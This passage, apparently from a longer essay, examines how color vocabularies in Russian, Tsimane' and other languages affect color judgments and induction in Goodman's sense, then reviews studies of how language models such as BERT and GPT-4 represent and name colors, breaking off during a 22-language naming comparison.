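Russian has no single word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) tested whether this distinction affects performance on a task that has a correct answer and requires little memory. Participants saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the two was identical to it. All three squares stayed on the screen until the participant answered. The colors came from a series of 20 blues, and the wrong answer was either two steps (near) or four steps (far) from the right one.

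Each participant did 136 trials with no other task, 136 while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and 136 while remembering a pattern of black squares in a grid. At the end, the Russian speakers sorted the 20 blues into *goluboy* and *siniy*, and the English speakers sorted them into light blue and dark blue. The researchers used each person's own boundary to decide which pairs crossed it. After exclusions, there were 21 people in each group. These are the average response times for near colors, in milliseconds:

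| Group and second task | Across the boundary | Same side | Advantage across the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, none | 1,164 | 1,288 | 124 |
| Russian, grid pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 108 |
| Russian, digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | −65 |
| English, none | 900 | 914 | 14 |
| English, grid pattern | 911 | 922 | 11 |
| English, digits | 952 | 955 | 3 |

Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster when the blues had different Russian names, but not while they were rehearsing digits. Remembering a grid did not remove this advantage, although that task was about as hard as remembering the digits in a pretest. When the two blues were far apart in shade, Russian speakers had no such advantage in any condition.

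The effect of the digits suggests that Russian had not permanently changed the participants' color vision. If years of speaking it had made their eyes or early visual processing more sensitive around the boundary, a few digits shouldn't have undone that. More likely, words were contributing while people made the decision. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* notes that this need not be a deliberate strategy, because people may use the names silently and spontaneously. The effect would still be relevant to induction, since people usually have words available when they make predictions in everyday life.

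The English speakers put their boundary between light and dark blue at 8.6 on the scale of 20, and the Russian speakers put theirs at 8.7. So the English speakers could draw the Russian distinction when asked, but the distinction didn't speed up their responses. Winawer and colleagues attribute the difference to habit, because Russian speakers have to make the distinction to talk about blue things in the usual way. This seems close to Goodman's entrenchment, except that Goodman counted only the use of words in predictions.

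The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In near trials without a second task, Russian speakers chose correctly 93 percent of the time when the colors were on the same side of the boundary, but only 87 percent when they were on opposite sides. They may therefore have been faster on opposite-side trials partly because they were less careful. The difference between the language groups persisted when the researchers controlled for accuracy, which is a reasonable answer to this concern. But the main comparisons between the groups had p-values of 0.036 and 0.038, not far below the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the groups were small.

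Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) repeated this kind of task and did not find the effect. Their Russian speakers responded faster across the boundary between *goluboy* and green, but not across the one between *goluboy* and *siniy*. Studies of other languages provide some support for the original claim. *Language and Color Perception* describes experiments in which Korean speakers showed an advantage at a boundary that English lacks, although both groups could detect equally small differences in color. It also describes brain recordings in which Greek speakers responded more strongly than English speakers to a change between light and dark blue. The choice of task may explain part of the disagreement. Wakui (2025), in *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison*, discusses a study in which people did two tasks with the same colors, and category boundaries affected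 only the task that encouraged them to think in categories.

The safest reading for induction is that Russian and English speakers judge the similarity of blues in nearly the same way. Any effect of Russian's two words for blue is small and depends on the task.

### New categories in an old language

If a community's words shape its guesses, learning another language might change how people guess. In *Concepts Are Restructured During Language Contact* (2023), Malik-Moraleda, Mahowald and colleagues looked for changes in naming among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in Bolivia. Tsimane' has two common words for green and blue, *shandyes* and *yụshñus*, but people who speak only Tsimane' use them interchangeably for the whole range. Bolivian Spanish separates *verde* (green), *celeste* (light blue) and *azul* (dark blue).

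The researchers asked 71 Tsimane' monolinguals, 30 Spanish monolinguals and 30 bilinguals to name 84 color chips, and then point out every chip that each word could describe. The bilinguals did both tasks once in each language. The bilinguals who answered a questionnaire had started learning Spanish at an average age of about twelve and still used Tsimane' about three quarters of the time.

To measure how well a group's words identify colors, the researchers computed the average surprisal of each chip *c*:

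S(c) = Σ P(w|c) × log₂[1 / P(c|w)]

The sum runs over all words *w*. P(w|c) is the probability that a speaker uses the word for that chip, and P(c|w) is the probability that a listener who hears the word picks that chip. If everybody used the same word for all 84 chips, each chip would score log₂ 84, or about 6.4. Each one-point drop in the score means the listener has roughly half as many chips to choose from.

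| Speakers and language of the test | Average surprisal | Roughly equivalent number of equally likely chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' monolinguals | 5.16 | 36 |
| Bilinguals, in Tsimane' | 4.42 | 21 |
| Bilinguals, in Spanish | 4.02 | 16 |
| Spanish monolinguals | 3.70 | 13 |

The bilinguals had made their Tsimane' words more precise. Most used *shandyes* for green chips and *yụshñus* for blue ones. They didn't borrow Spanish words, and they didn't copy the Spanish system exactly, since they had no separate Tsimane' category for light blue. The researchers also calculated how far apart the ranges of the words for green and blue were, where 0 means identical. The score was 0.10 for Tsimane' monolinguals, 1.18 for bilinguals in Tsimane', 6.16 for bilinguals in Spanish and 10.65 for Spanish monolinguals. The order of these scores means more than their size, because the higher ones depend heavily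 on how the calculation treats chips that nobody chose for one of the words.

Learning Spanish may not have caused the change in naming. All the bilinguals lived in San Borja, a town more industrialized than the monolinguals' communities, and people there may need to talk about color more often. Malik-Moraleda and colleagues acknowledge this and note that other researchers have had trouble replicating the small effects in earlier studies of bilinguals. The change in naming is much larger here, but the study includes no test of memory, learning or prediction.

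The result also complicates Goodman's account. Because entrenchment belongs to a word's extension, a word that changes its range can't simply keep its record of successful predictions. Suppose a monolingual speaker and her bilingual grandson both predict that the next fruit on a tree will be *shandyes*. A blue fruit would prove her right but him wrong, because his category is narrower, so her past successes with the word don't count as successes for his category. He might instead draw on Spanish speakers' successful predictions with *verde*, since the researchers found no significant difference between the chips that bilinguals chose for *shandyes* and for *verde*.

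### Ten pieces of a blue mineral

Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, emphasizes that "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" can't both be true, so anyone making the induction has to choose between them. Ordinary differences between color vocabularies usually don't force such a choice.

Suppose geologists dig up ten samples of a new mineral, all of them light blue. An English speaker concludes that every sample of the mineral is blue. A Russian speaker concludes that every sample is *goluboy*. Assume that English speakers would call every *goluboy* thing blue, which is at least roughly true.

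| The eleventh sample | "All samples are blue" | "All samples are *goluboy*" |
|---|---|---|
| Light blue | Still stands | Still stands |
| Dark blue | Still stands | Refuted |
| Green | Refuted | Refuted |

The Russian speaker's hypothesis is stronger and riskier than the English speaker's, because he specifies the shade and she leaves it open. If his hypothesis is true, hers is too, so any sample that refutes hers also refutes his. They may still bet differently, since she might accept odds on a dark sample that he would refuse.

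She could also say "light blue". On Goodman's account, that phrase would share the whole record of *goluboy* if the two applied to exactly the same things. Winawer and colleagues found almost identical average boundaries in the two groups, but individual boundaries in both typically fell more than two steps from the average, so even two Russian speakers may not mean exactly the same thing by *goluboy*.

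Goodman's rule that a better entrenched hypothesis overrides its rival works against grue-like predictions in both languages. Suppose a predicate applies to things examined before *t* if they are light blue and to all other things if they are dark blue. The ten samples fit it perfectly, but neither community has a record of projecting it, so both *blue* and *goluboy* override it. The rule doesn't choose between *blue* and *goluboy*, because the *goluboy* hypothesis implies the *blue* one. Both are projectible, and the rule doesn't determine whether ten samples are enough to justify the narrower prediction.

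Evidence about other minerals could help the speakers judge how uniform this one is, as evidence about other bags did in Goodman's marble example. If other minerals from the same region each came in a single shade, both speakers would have a reason to expect another light blue sample. If those minerals ranged from pale to dark, both would have a reason to predict only that the next sample will be blue. Hatef cites a similar argument by the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, that a few samples, or even one, are enough when the whole population is uniform in the relevant property. Speakers might base their first guess about the mineral's uniformity on their vocabulary, but this evidence could correct it.

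When color is the basis of the prediction instead of its content, it is the English speaker who takes the greater risk. Suppose both speakers discover that the light blue samples dissolve in acid, and then somebody finds a dark blue one. If the English speaker has concluded that all blue samples dissolve, she expects this one to dissolve too. The Russian speaker, who has concluded only that all *goluboy* samples dissolve, makes no prediction about it. An experiment that teaches people a new property of one color has this form. If Russian speakers extended the property less far than English speakers did, they would be showing more caution about dark blue, not a belief that dark blue things lack the property.

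### When ordinary categories disagree

When color categories overlap, speakers of different languages can make opposite predictions from the same evidence. Suppose that a yellow sample of some other mineral dissolves in acid and a bluish green one does not. An English speaker may expect a yellowish green sample not to dissolve, because it is green like the bluish green one. A Berinmo speaker may expect it to dissolve, because it and the yellow sample are both *wor*.

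Neither *green* nor *wor* is contrived in the way *grue* is. The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, whose theory Scholz (2025) discusses in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, represents concepts as regions in a space where distance stands for dissimilarity. He proposes that a natural concept must be convex, meaning that anything lying between two members is also a member. Ordinary color categories, including these two, can at least roughly meet this condition.

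To apply the test to *grue*, one has to add the date of examination to the space as another dimension. A deep green stone first examined a day before *t* and a barely blue one first examined a month after *t* are both grue. The point halfway between them is a green stone first examined about two weeks after *t*, which is not grue, so the category fails. Goodman could reply that someone raised on *grue* and *bleen* would choose different dimensions, on which *green* would be the category with the gap. That reply has little force in the dispute between *green* and *wor*, because English and Berinmo speakers have the same kind of eyes and neither category depends on a date. But convexity gives no reason to prefer one of these two categories over the other.

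Goodman's rules apply here because "all green samples resist acid" and "all *wor* samples dissolve" make conflicting predictions about an unexamined stone that is both green and *wor*. Which hypothesis the rules favor depends on whose past projections count. If each community uses only its own record, the rules favor the first hypothesis for English speakers and the second for Berinmo speakers. Both groups have then followed the rules correctly, although one of them will be wrong. Hatef calls this a relativistic consequence of Goodman's theory.

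Combining the two records raises other problems. If *green* and *wor* count as equally well entrenched, Goodman's rules support no prediction about the stone. If past projections are added up, *green* would almost certainly count as better entrenched because English has far more speakers, but the number of speakers has no bearing on what acid does to a mineral. The rules compare degrees of entrenchment but include no method for weighing one community's record against another's.

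Unlike the hypotheses about *grue* before *t*, these two can be tested now, because the yellowish green stone is available and a drop of acid on it would refute one of them.

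## What English text alone teaches a model about color

A text-trained model learns about color only from what people have written. English writers often mention that emeralds are green and tomatoes are red. They rarely mention that red is more like orange than like green, because readers can see that for themselves. Even so, several experiments since 2021 have found that language models reproduce much of the human ordering of colors. Some of the highest scores are weaker evidence about the models than they seem, because the researchers' calculations already included data on how English speakers name colors.

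### Eighteen color words in three models

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compares word vectors from language models with the positions of colors in CIELAB. The color words came from a survey in which 51 speakers of American English gave each of the 330 color chips a one-word name. The speakers used 122 words, and the researchers kept the 18 that came up at least 100 times. These are the eleven English basic terms plus *maroon*, *peach*, *olive*, *turquoise*, *violet*, *lavender* and *aqua*. For each word, the researchers averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the chips that speakers had given that name.

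The three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, are very small by current standards. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in missing words, and ELECTRA learns by spotting words that another program has replaced. None of them trained on images. A model's vector for a word depends on the surrounding text, so the researchers obtained vectors for each color word alone, in sentences sampled from web pages, and in 366 template sentences, such as "the skirt is red", in which only the color word changed from one color to the next.

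For comparison, they also tested simpler vectors. Some came from fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Others came directly from counts of the words that appear within one, two or three words of each color word on web pages.

Abdou and colleagues scored all these vectors in two ways. One, the similarity score, is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between the similarities among the 18 word vectors and those among the 18 average colors. It is based on comparisons such as whether red is closer to orange than to green, and equals the proportion on which the model and CIELAB agree minus the proportion on which they disagree.

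The other score comes from a linear map, which predicts each CIELAB coordinate as a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. The researchers fitted the weights on some of the 330 chips and tested them on the rest. The score is the proportion of the variation in the coordinates that the map predicts, minus the proportion it predicts after the researchers shuffle the coordinates among the chips.

| Source of the vectors | Similarity (τ), best layer | Similarity (τ), average layer | Linear map, best layer | Linear map, average layer |
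|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word alone | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| BERT, web sentences | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| BERT, template sentences | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, word alone | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| ELECTRA, web sentences | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ELECTRA, template sentences | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| fastText | 0.23 | – | 0.72 | – |
| Word counts | 0.11–0.17 | – | 0.70–0.72 | – |

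A τ of 0.24 means that BERT and CIELAB agree on about 62 percent of the comparisons, when guessing would give 50 percent. The match is modest but unlikely to be luck, because none of the correlations remained significant when the researchers shuffled the average colors among the words. Smaller versions of BERT matched CIELAB less well, with a τ of 0.08 for the smallest. Other researchers have since reported related findings for other language models, according to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026).

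BERT and CIELAB agree mostly on broad groups of colors. In both, the nearest neighbors of *violet* include *purple*, *lavender*, *pink* and *orange*, and the most distant words include *aqua*, *olive*, *black* and *gray*. Within such groups, BERT's ordering did not consistently match CIELAB's, so we can infer little from the score about the boundary between green and blue.

### English names inside the linear map

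The linear-map scores look much more impressive, and readers could easily take 0.76 to mean that BERT has recovered three quarters of human color space. But the model never received a chip, only words. To give each chip a vector, Abdou and colleagues averaged the vectors of the names that survey participants had used for it, weighted by how many had used each one:

vector of chip *c* = Σ P(w|c) × vector of word *w*

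Here P(w|c) is the proportion of speakers who called the chip *w*. The measure therefore includes English naming data, which could produce a high score even if the word vectors contained no information about color.

Suppose we replace the model's vectors with arbitrary ones, using (1, 0, 0) for *green*, (0, 1, 0) for *blue* and (0, 0, 1) for *red*, so that all three words are equally far apart. A chip that 60 percent of speakers call green and 40 percent call blue gets the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0). If green chips average −40 on CIELAB's green–red coordinate and blue chips average 0, the map can use those averages as its weights and predict 0.6 × (−40) + 0.4 × 0 = −24 for this chip. This is a sensible guess for a bluish green, and it comes entirely from the survey.

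The same reasoning applies to 18 words. If no word's vector is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can give each word any position in CIELAB, so the best fit doesn't depend on the vectors. Eighteen random lists of 1,024 numbers, the length of BERT's vectors, would almost certainly meet this condition. A good model's vectors might still fit somewhat better, because the researchers' method penalizes large weights and some arrangements of words need smaller weights than others. Shuffling the chips' coordinates doesn't answer this objection, since it breaks the link between names and colors for arbitrary vectors too. Abdou and colleagues did not test arbitrary vectors, so the objection rests on algebra, and the size of the effect is unknown.

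Their own results fit it well, though. When BERT received each color word alone, its average similarity score was 0.01, so its vectors had essentially no color-like arrangement, but the average linear-map score was still 0.73. Simple word counts scored 0.70 to 0.72, nearly as high as the language models. The map also did worst on some of the chips that people usually call *green* or *blue*. Each of those names covers many chips, and a map that relies on names has little to distinguish chips that share one.

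A more favorable explanation for the mismatch between the two scores is that the similarity score weights every number in a vector equally, while the linear map can pick out the few that carry information about color. Both explanations could be partly right. Either way, the similarity scores are the safer evidence, because a model can score well on them only if its vectors for similar colors are similar.

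*Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) tested a linear map on a much harder set of names. The data were 953,522 colors and descriptions from a website where anyone can name a color, with entries such as "rotten meat red" and "mysterious skyscape". Each description had its own vector, so the map couldn't depend on survey averages for a handful of words. With BERT's vectors, it scored only about 0.40 for descriptions that contained a color word and 0.38 for those that didn't. The match got worse as the descriptions became more subjective.

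This is a large drop from 0.75, though the two scores are calculated slightly differently. People might also do badly, since "mysterious skyscape" doesn't specify a shade. The models did surprisingly well on a second task, in which Loyola and colleagues gave them pairs of descriptions with a blank between them, as in "rotten meat red is … than ripe red pepper", and checked how high the models ranked the right comparative, here *darker*. They often ranked it first, even for subjective descriptions.

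The researchers looked more closely at three groups of yellow descriptions, about taxis, the sun and bananas. They scored each comparison as 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, then averaged the scores. A model that always ranked the right answer first would score 1, and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5.

| Descriptions | Match with color space | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
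| Taxis | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Sun | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Bananas | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| All three together | 0.45 | 0.68 |

The models could apparently order many descriptions by lightness or depth without placing them accurately in color space. But a model could get some comparisons right just by favoring common words such as *darker*, so the scores probably overstate what the models had learned about the colors.

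### How color gets into text

If writers seldom say which colors are alike, a model must learn it from something else in the text, most likely the words that appear near color words. People use *red* and *orange* to describe many of the same things, such as fires, sunsets and autumn leaves, and use *blue* for them less often.

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

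PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

P(x, y) is the proportion of all counted word pairs that consist of *x* and *y*, and P(x) and P(y) are the proportions that contain each word. A PMI of 1 means the words occur together twice as often as they would by chance, and −1 means half as often. The table shows invented counts for 640 word pairs, with the PMI in brackets.

| | *flame* | *rust* | *pond* | *sea* |
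|---|---|---|---|---|
| *red* | 80 (1) | 40 (0) | 20 (−1) | 20 (−1) |
| *orange* | 40 (0) | 80 (1) | 20 (−1) | 20 (−1) |
| *green* | 20 (−1) | 20 (−1) | 80 (1) | 40 (0) |
| *blue* | 20 (−1) | 20 (−1) | 40 (0) | 80 (1) |

*Red* and *flame* each appear in a quarter of the pairs, so they would be expected by chance to occur together in one sixteenth of them, or 40. They occur together 80 times, which gives a PMI of 1. Each color word's row of PMI values can be treated as a vector. Cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1, is 0.67 for *red* and *orange*, 0.67 for *green* and *blue*, and −0.67 for *red* and *green*. The warm colors group together, as do the cool ones, even though the table contains no direct comparisons between colors.

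The table reflects the writers' color categories as well as facts about fire and water. Suppose that Vietnamese writers described the same things but used *xanh* for everything in the last two rows. The merged row would have PMI values of −1, −1, 0.58 and 0.58, and its similarity to the English rows for *green* and *blue* would be 0.91 in both cases. A model trained on this text would have no evidence that the pond and the sea differed in color, unless the writers used other words to specify the shade.

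A language model doesn't build such a table, but it has to pick up many of the same regularities to predict words well. Abdou and colleagues' word counts, which were PMI values, had a significant match with CIELAB when they covered three words on either side. The match was weaker than that of the large models in context. The researchers also looked for features of English usage that go with a better match, and three of their findings help explain what the models learn from:

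- Words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as *Red Army* or *Black Death*, match less well. These phrases mostly don't describe a color that anyone saw.
- Words that modify many different nouns match better.
- Words that appear more often in statements of the form "the banana is yellow" do not match significantly better.

The models seem to learn color similarity more from ordinary description than from explicit statements about what color things are. They also match human color similarity better for warm colors, such as red and yellow, than for greens and blues. Abdou and colleagues connect this with the finding by Gibson and colleagues that people communicate warm colors more efficiently than cool ones, perhaps because objects people care about are often warm-colored and backgrounds are often cool. English-trained models therefore reproduce human color similarity least well among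 greens and blues, where *xanh*, *burou* and the English words divide colors differently.

Huh and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that text and images could lead a model to learn the same similarities. They imagine a world made of events that observers can record either as pixels or as words. A learning program receives two records and has to judge whether they occurred close together or come from unrelated moments. It does best if the similarity between the vectors it assigns them equals their pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant. If every event has its own distinct record in each medium, the probabilities are the same for pixels as for words, so the PMI values and the similarities are the same too.

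To test the idea on color, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The pixels in each pair were no more than four pixels apart. They sorted the pixels into a grid of colors and treated each cell as a separate symbol, so the program had no information about which cells were close together. Then they calculated the PMI for every pair of colors and arranged the colors in three dimensions, with high-PMI pairs close together. They made similar arrangements for 20 English color words, using vectors from RoBERTa and a related model.

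All three cases gave roughly the same layout after the results were rotated and scaled to line up with CIELAB. The evidence is a set of side-by-side plots, so it is hard to say how good the match is. The photographs work because neighboring pixels usually show the same surface, where colors change gradually. Cameras also record light in three channels chosen to suit human eyes, so human vision influences this test as well.

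Huh and colleagues did not use Abdou and colleagues' linear map because, they wrote, it "distorts distances and easily overfits with only 20 samples". Their approach avoids this by preserving the distances between the word vectors instead of fitting weights to CIELAB.

The result suggests one way a model without Quine's innate spacing of qualities could acquire something like it. The colors of things and people's descriptions of them are regular enough to supply much of the spacing. But Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical argument holds strictly only when each event has its own record. Color words don't meet that condition, because each covers many shades. When records leave information out, Huh and colleagues expect the shared information to limit how closely the similarities can match. In a separate test, they found that longer, more detailed captions brought a language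 model's vectors closer to those of vision models. Two languages that leave out different distinctions could therefore lead to different similarities, even if their speakers see and describe the same world.

### Asking GPT-4 about colors

Researchers can also ask a model how similar two colors are. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) did this with three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared the models' ratings with human ratings from a 1954 study of 14 colors across the visible spectrum, which make 91 pairs. They described each color by its hex code, the six-character code that web pages use to specify amounts of red, green and blue light. For each pair, they asked for a similarity rating between 0 and 1 ten times and averaged the answers.

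GPT-4's average ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, and the correlations for the other two models were also above 0.6. When the researchers placed the colors on a plane according to GPT-4's ratings, the colors formed the familiar color wheel, with violet next to red even though the two are at opposite ends of the spectrum.

This is far higher than BERT's 0.24, but the two are different kinds of correlation and come from different tasks. The BERT test measured whether the model's vectors reflected color similarity without any instructions, whereas GPT-4 received instructions, numerical codes and three sample pairs with their human ratings. Converting the codes in the samples to ordinary numbers shows how much the samples could have helped.

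| First color (red, green, blue) | Second color (red, green, blue) | Straight-line distance between the codes | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255, 87, 0 | 255, 155, 0 | 68 | 0.76 |
| 179, 255, 0 | 0, 255, 97 | 204 | 0.45 |
| 255, 0, 0 | 0, 178, 255 | 402 | 0.02 |

The ratings fall almost in a straight line as the distance between the codes grows. A line through the first and last rows predicts 0.46 for the middle one, and the actual rating is 0.45. A program with access to the codes but no other information about color could have derived a fairly good rule from these examples. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 did this. When the researchers asked it to explain its ratings, it mentioned hue, brightness and the color spectrum, but a model's explanation of how it produced a number isn't necessarily accurate.

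GPT-4 may also have seen the human color ratings during training, since they had been in print for decades. That can't explain its similar success with musical pitch, where it scored 0.92 on new data that Marjieh and colleagues collected. On vocal consonants, the other new data set, it scored 0.57, and two halves of the human group agreed with each other at only 0.46.

Unlike the earlier models, GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but it improved about as much on sounds and tastes as on color. Its advantage over the average of the other two models was 0.15 for color, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants. Learning about color from images should have produced a larger gain for color, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to better training on text. They also asked the models to name the 330 chips in English and in Russian, and GPT-4's categories changed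 with the language.

Hex codes may be an important source of color knowledge for text-trained models. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations*, point out that web text includes the code behind pages. A page about lemons may contain both the word *lemon* and the exact code for a yellow, which links the word to a color more precisely than ordinary prose could. "Text alone" can therefore include more information about color than the phrase suggests.

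Researchers asked GPT-4 how strongly it associated each of 71 colors, given as hex codes, with each of 70 concepts, from *banana* to *justice*. They compared its answers with those of 720 people who had seen the colors on a screen. For each concept, they correlated the model's ratings with the average human ratings across the 71 colors. The mean correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human group. Correlations for individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93, with 0.90 for *apple* and 0.61 for *strawberry*. Showing GPT-4 all 71 colors before it answered made no real difference, and averaging ten answers per question raised the mean only to 0.69.

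GPT-4 did best on concepts that people associate strongly with a few colors. Once the researchers took this into account, it no longer mattered whether a concept was concrete or abstract. In the journal version of the study, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) added a test in which people had to work out what the colors in charts meant. Color schemes based on GPT-4's ratings were easy to interpret and sometimes worked better than schemes based on human ratings. The participants in the original experiments were from the United States and the prompts were in English, so the study can't separate associations that everyone shares from those specific to one culture.

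### Senses that text describes less well

The success with color does not extend to everything people learn through their bodies. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of 4,442 English words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Some questions concerned features such as how pleasant or concrete a word's meaning is. Others asked how much people experience the thing through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body. At first the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing.

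All four models rated each feature, and the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other.

| Kind of feature | Comparisons (models × features) | No evidence that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a particular sense or action | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on sensory and motor features. Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone gives an impoverished picture of sensory and motor experience. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) studies how additional training can narrow this gap.

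These results conflict less with the color experiments than they might seem to, because rating how strongly people experience a flower through smell is a very different task from judging whether red is closer to orange than to green. A model could reproduce the whole color wheel and still misestimate how much people rely on sight when they think about a flower. Xu and colleagues mention that people can learn about color through language, in contrast to movement, which writers describe less often.

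They disagree with Marjieh and colleagues about the value of training on images. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features most closely related to vision, and this relationship accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in its improvement. The figure for Gemini and PaLM was about 26 percent. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and the companies have not published enough about the training to isolate the effect of images. Abdou and colleagues had a cleaner comparison, though with small models. In preliminary tests, they found no major difference between text-only models and two models also trained on images or video.

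### Learning about color without seeing it

People who have been blind from birth also have to learn about color from language. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review by researchers who study abstract concepts, reports that they know red is closer to orange than to green and that colors form a circle, though John Locke thought they could never really understand color. So people can learn the basic ordering of colors from sighted people's words, without the enormous training data or other special features of language models.

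Knowledge of color appears to depend on different parts of the brain in sighted and blind people. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which both groups judged the similarity of color words while a scanner recorded their brain activity. In sighted people, activity in a color area of the visual cortex reflected how similar the colors were, while in blind people, activity in areas associated with language did. Two people can therefore give similar answers about color but arrive at them differently, and the same may be true of a model and a person whose answers match.

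Judy Sein Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues at Johns Hopkins University asked twenty blind adults and twenty sighted adults to rate how likely it was that two randomly chosen things of the same kind, such as two lemons or two cars, would have the same color. The blind participants were less likely to know the color of a particular kind of thing, but both groups expected natural things to be much more consistent in color than manufactured things. The National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021) summarizes the study.

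They made the same distinction for invented objects, so they weren't just repeating facts they had heard. Both groups gave manufactured things higher ratings when asked whether two people would use an object for the same purpose, so they didn't regard natural things as more consistent in every way.

This is the kind of projection Goodman described with his bags of marbles. Someone who believes that each kind of fruit has a characteristic color can learn the color of one unfamiliar fruit and predict the color of the next. The blind participants had learned from language which kinds of things support that prediction, even when they had not learned the color itself. The study doesn't test whether people extend a property from one shade to another, and it leaves open how different two lemons can look and still count as the same color. That limit may depend on a speaker's vocabulary.

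Blind people are an imperfect analogy for a text-trained model. They can ask questions in conversation and connect what people say about ripe fruit or hot metal with things they have tasted and touched. They also need far less language. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. But research with blind people shows more clearly than the vector studies that knowing about colors differs from relying on them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants accurately named the colors of fruits and vegetables but didn't use color when asked to sort the same foods into groups. A language model might likewise represent color similarities correctly without using them to infer which things share a new property.

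## One model questioned in many languages

Most experiments on color in text-trained models have used English, so they can't show whether a model's categories depend on the language. Since 2023, researchers have asked individual models to name the same colors in several languages and compared the answers with those of native speakers. The models' categories change with the language, roughly as people's do. But a model could produce this result just by switching words, without changing which colors it represents as similar.

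### GPT-4 in English and Russian

Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the 330 color chips in English and Russian from their hex codes. They first asked it for 15 basic colors in each language. Then they gave it one code at a time, with the 15 names in random order, and asked which name fitted best. They repeated this ten times for each chip and kept the most frequent answer. For comparison, 103 British English speakers and 51 Russian speakers saw the colors on a screen and chose from the same lists. The table gives the adjusted Rand index for each comparison.

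| Naming maps compared | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and people | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 and people | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 and people | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Two groups of people | 0.73–0.75 | – |

The last row compares the British participants with English speakers whom Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown had tested in a laboratory. GPT-4 still fell well short of the level of agreement between these two groups. Its lead over GPT-3.5 is clear in English, but in Russian the margins of error overlap.

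GPT-4 did reproduce the Russian distinction between *goluboy* and *siniy*. It also made a similar division among the purples.

| Most frequent Russian name | Chips, GPT-4 | Chips, Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| *siniy* (dark blue) | 18 | 29 |
| *goluboy* (light blue) | 33 | 26 |
| *fioletovyy* (violet) | 27 | 32 |
| *lilovyy* (lilac) | 20 | 18 |

GPT-4 used the two Russian words for blue for 51 chips in total, and people used them for 55. But people used *siniy* for slightly more than half of theirs, while GPT-4 used it for only about a third. GPT-4 made the distinction but apparently put the boundary among darker shades. GPT-3.5, which was not trained on images, also separated light from dark blue, so a model can learn the distinction from text.

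GPT-4 also overused *turquoise*, which was its most frequent choice for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people, possibly because it learned color names largely from the hex codes in web pages. A list of web colors gives *turquoise* and *blue* one code each, even though people say "blue" far more often. GPT-4's naming got worse when the researchers described the chips by their CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes, but its similarity ratings did not.

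OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so these results are now part of the history of language models, and later models may name colors differently.

### Twenty-two languages

A fixed list of answers limits what such an experiment can reveal, especially when the list comes from the model under test. Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception*, let people and models choose their own words. They recruited 2,280 people online across 22 languages, each of whom named 50 of the 330 chips. GPT-4 named every chip from its hex code 50 times in each language. The instructions, professionally translated into each language, were to give a common, everyday color name as a single, non-compound word.

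The researchers wanted to know whether globalization is making color vocabularies more alike. They treated GPT-4 as an extreme case because it had learned from writing in many languages from around the world. If that exposure had given it a single set of categories, its naming maps should have looked much the same in every language, but they did not.

To compare vocabularies, Niedermann and colleagues needed a count that gives little weight to words covering only a few chips. They used this formula:

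N = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

The sum runs over all the words, and p is the share of the chips that a word covers. Ten words that each cover a tenth of the chips give an N of 10. If one of the ten covers nearly all the chips, N is close to 1. The table gives N for the four languages for which the researchers printed naming maps from both people and GPT-4.

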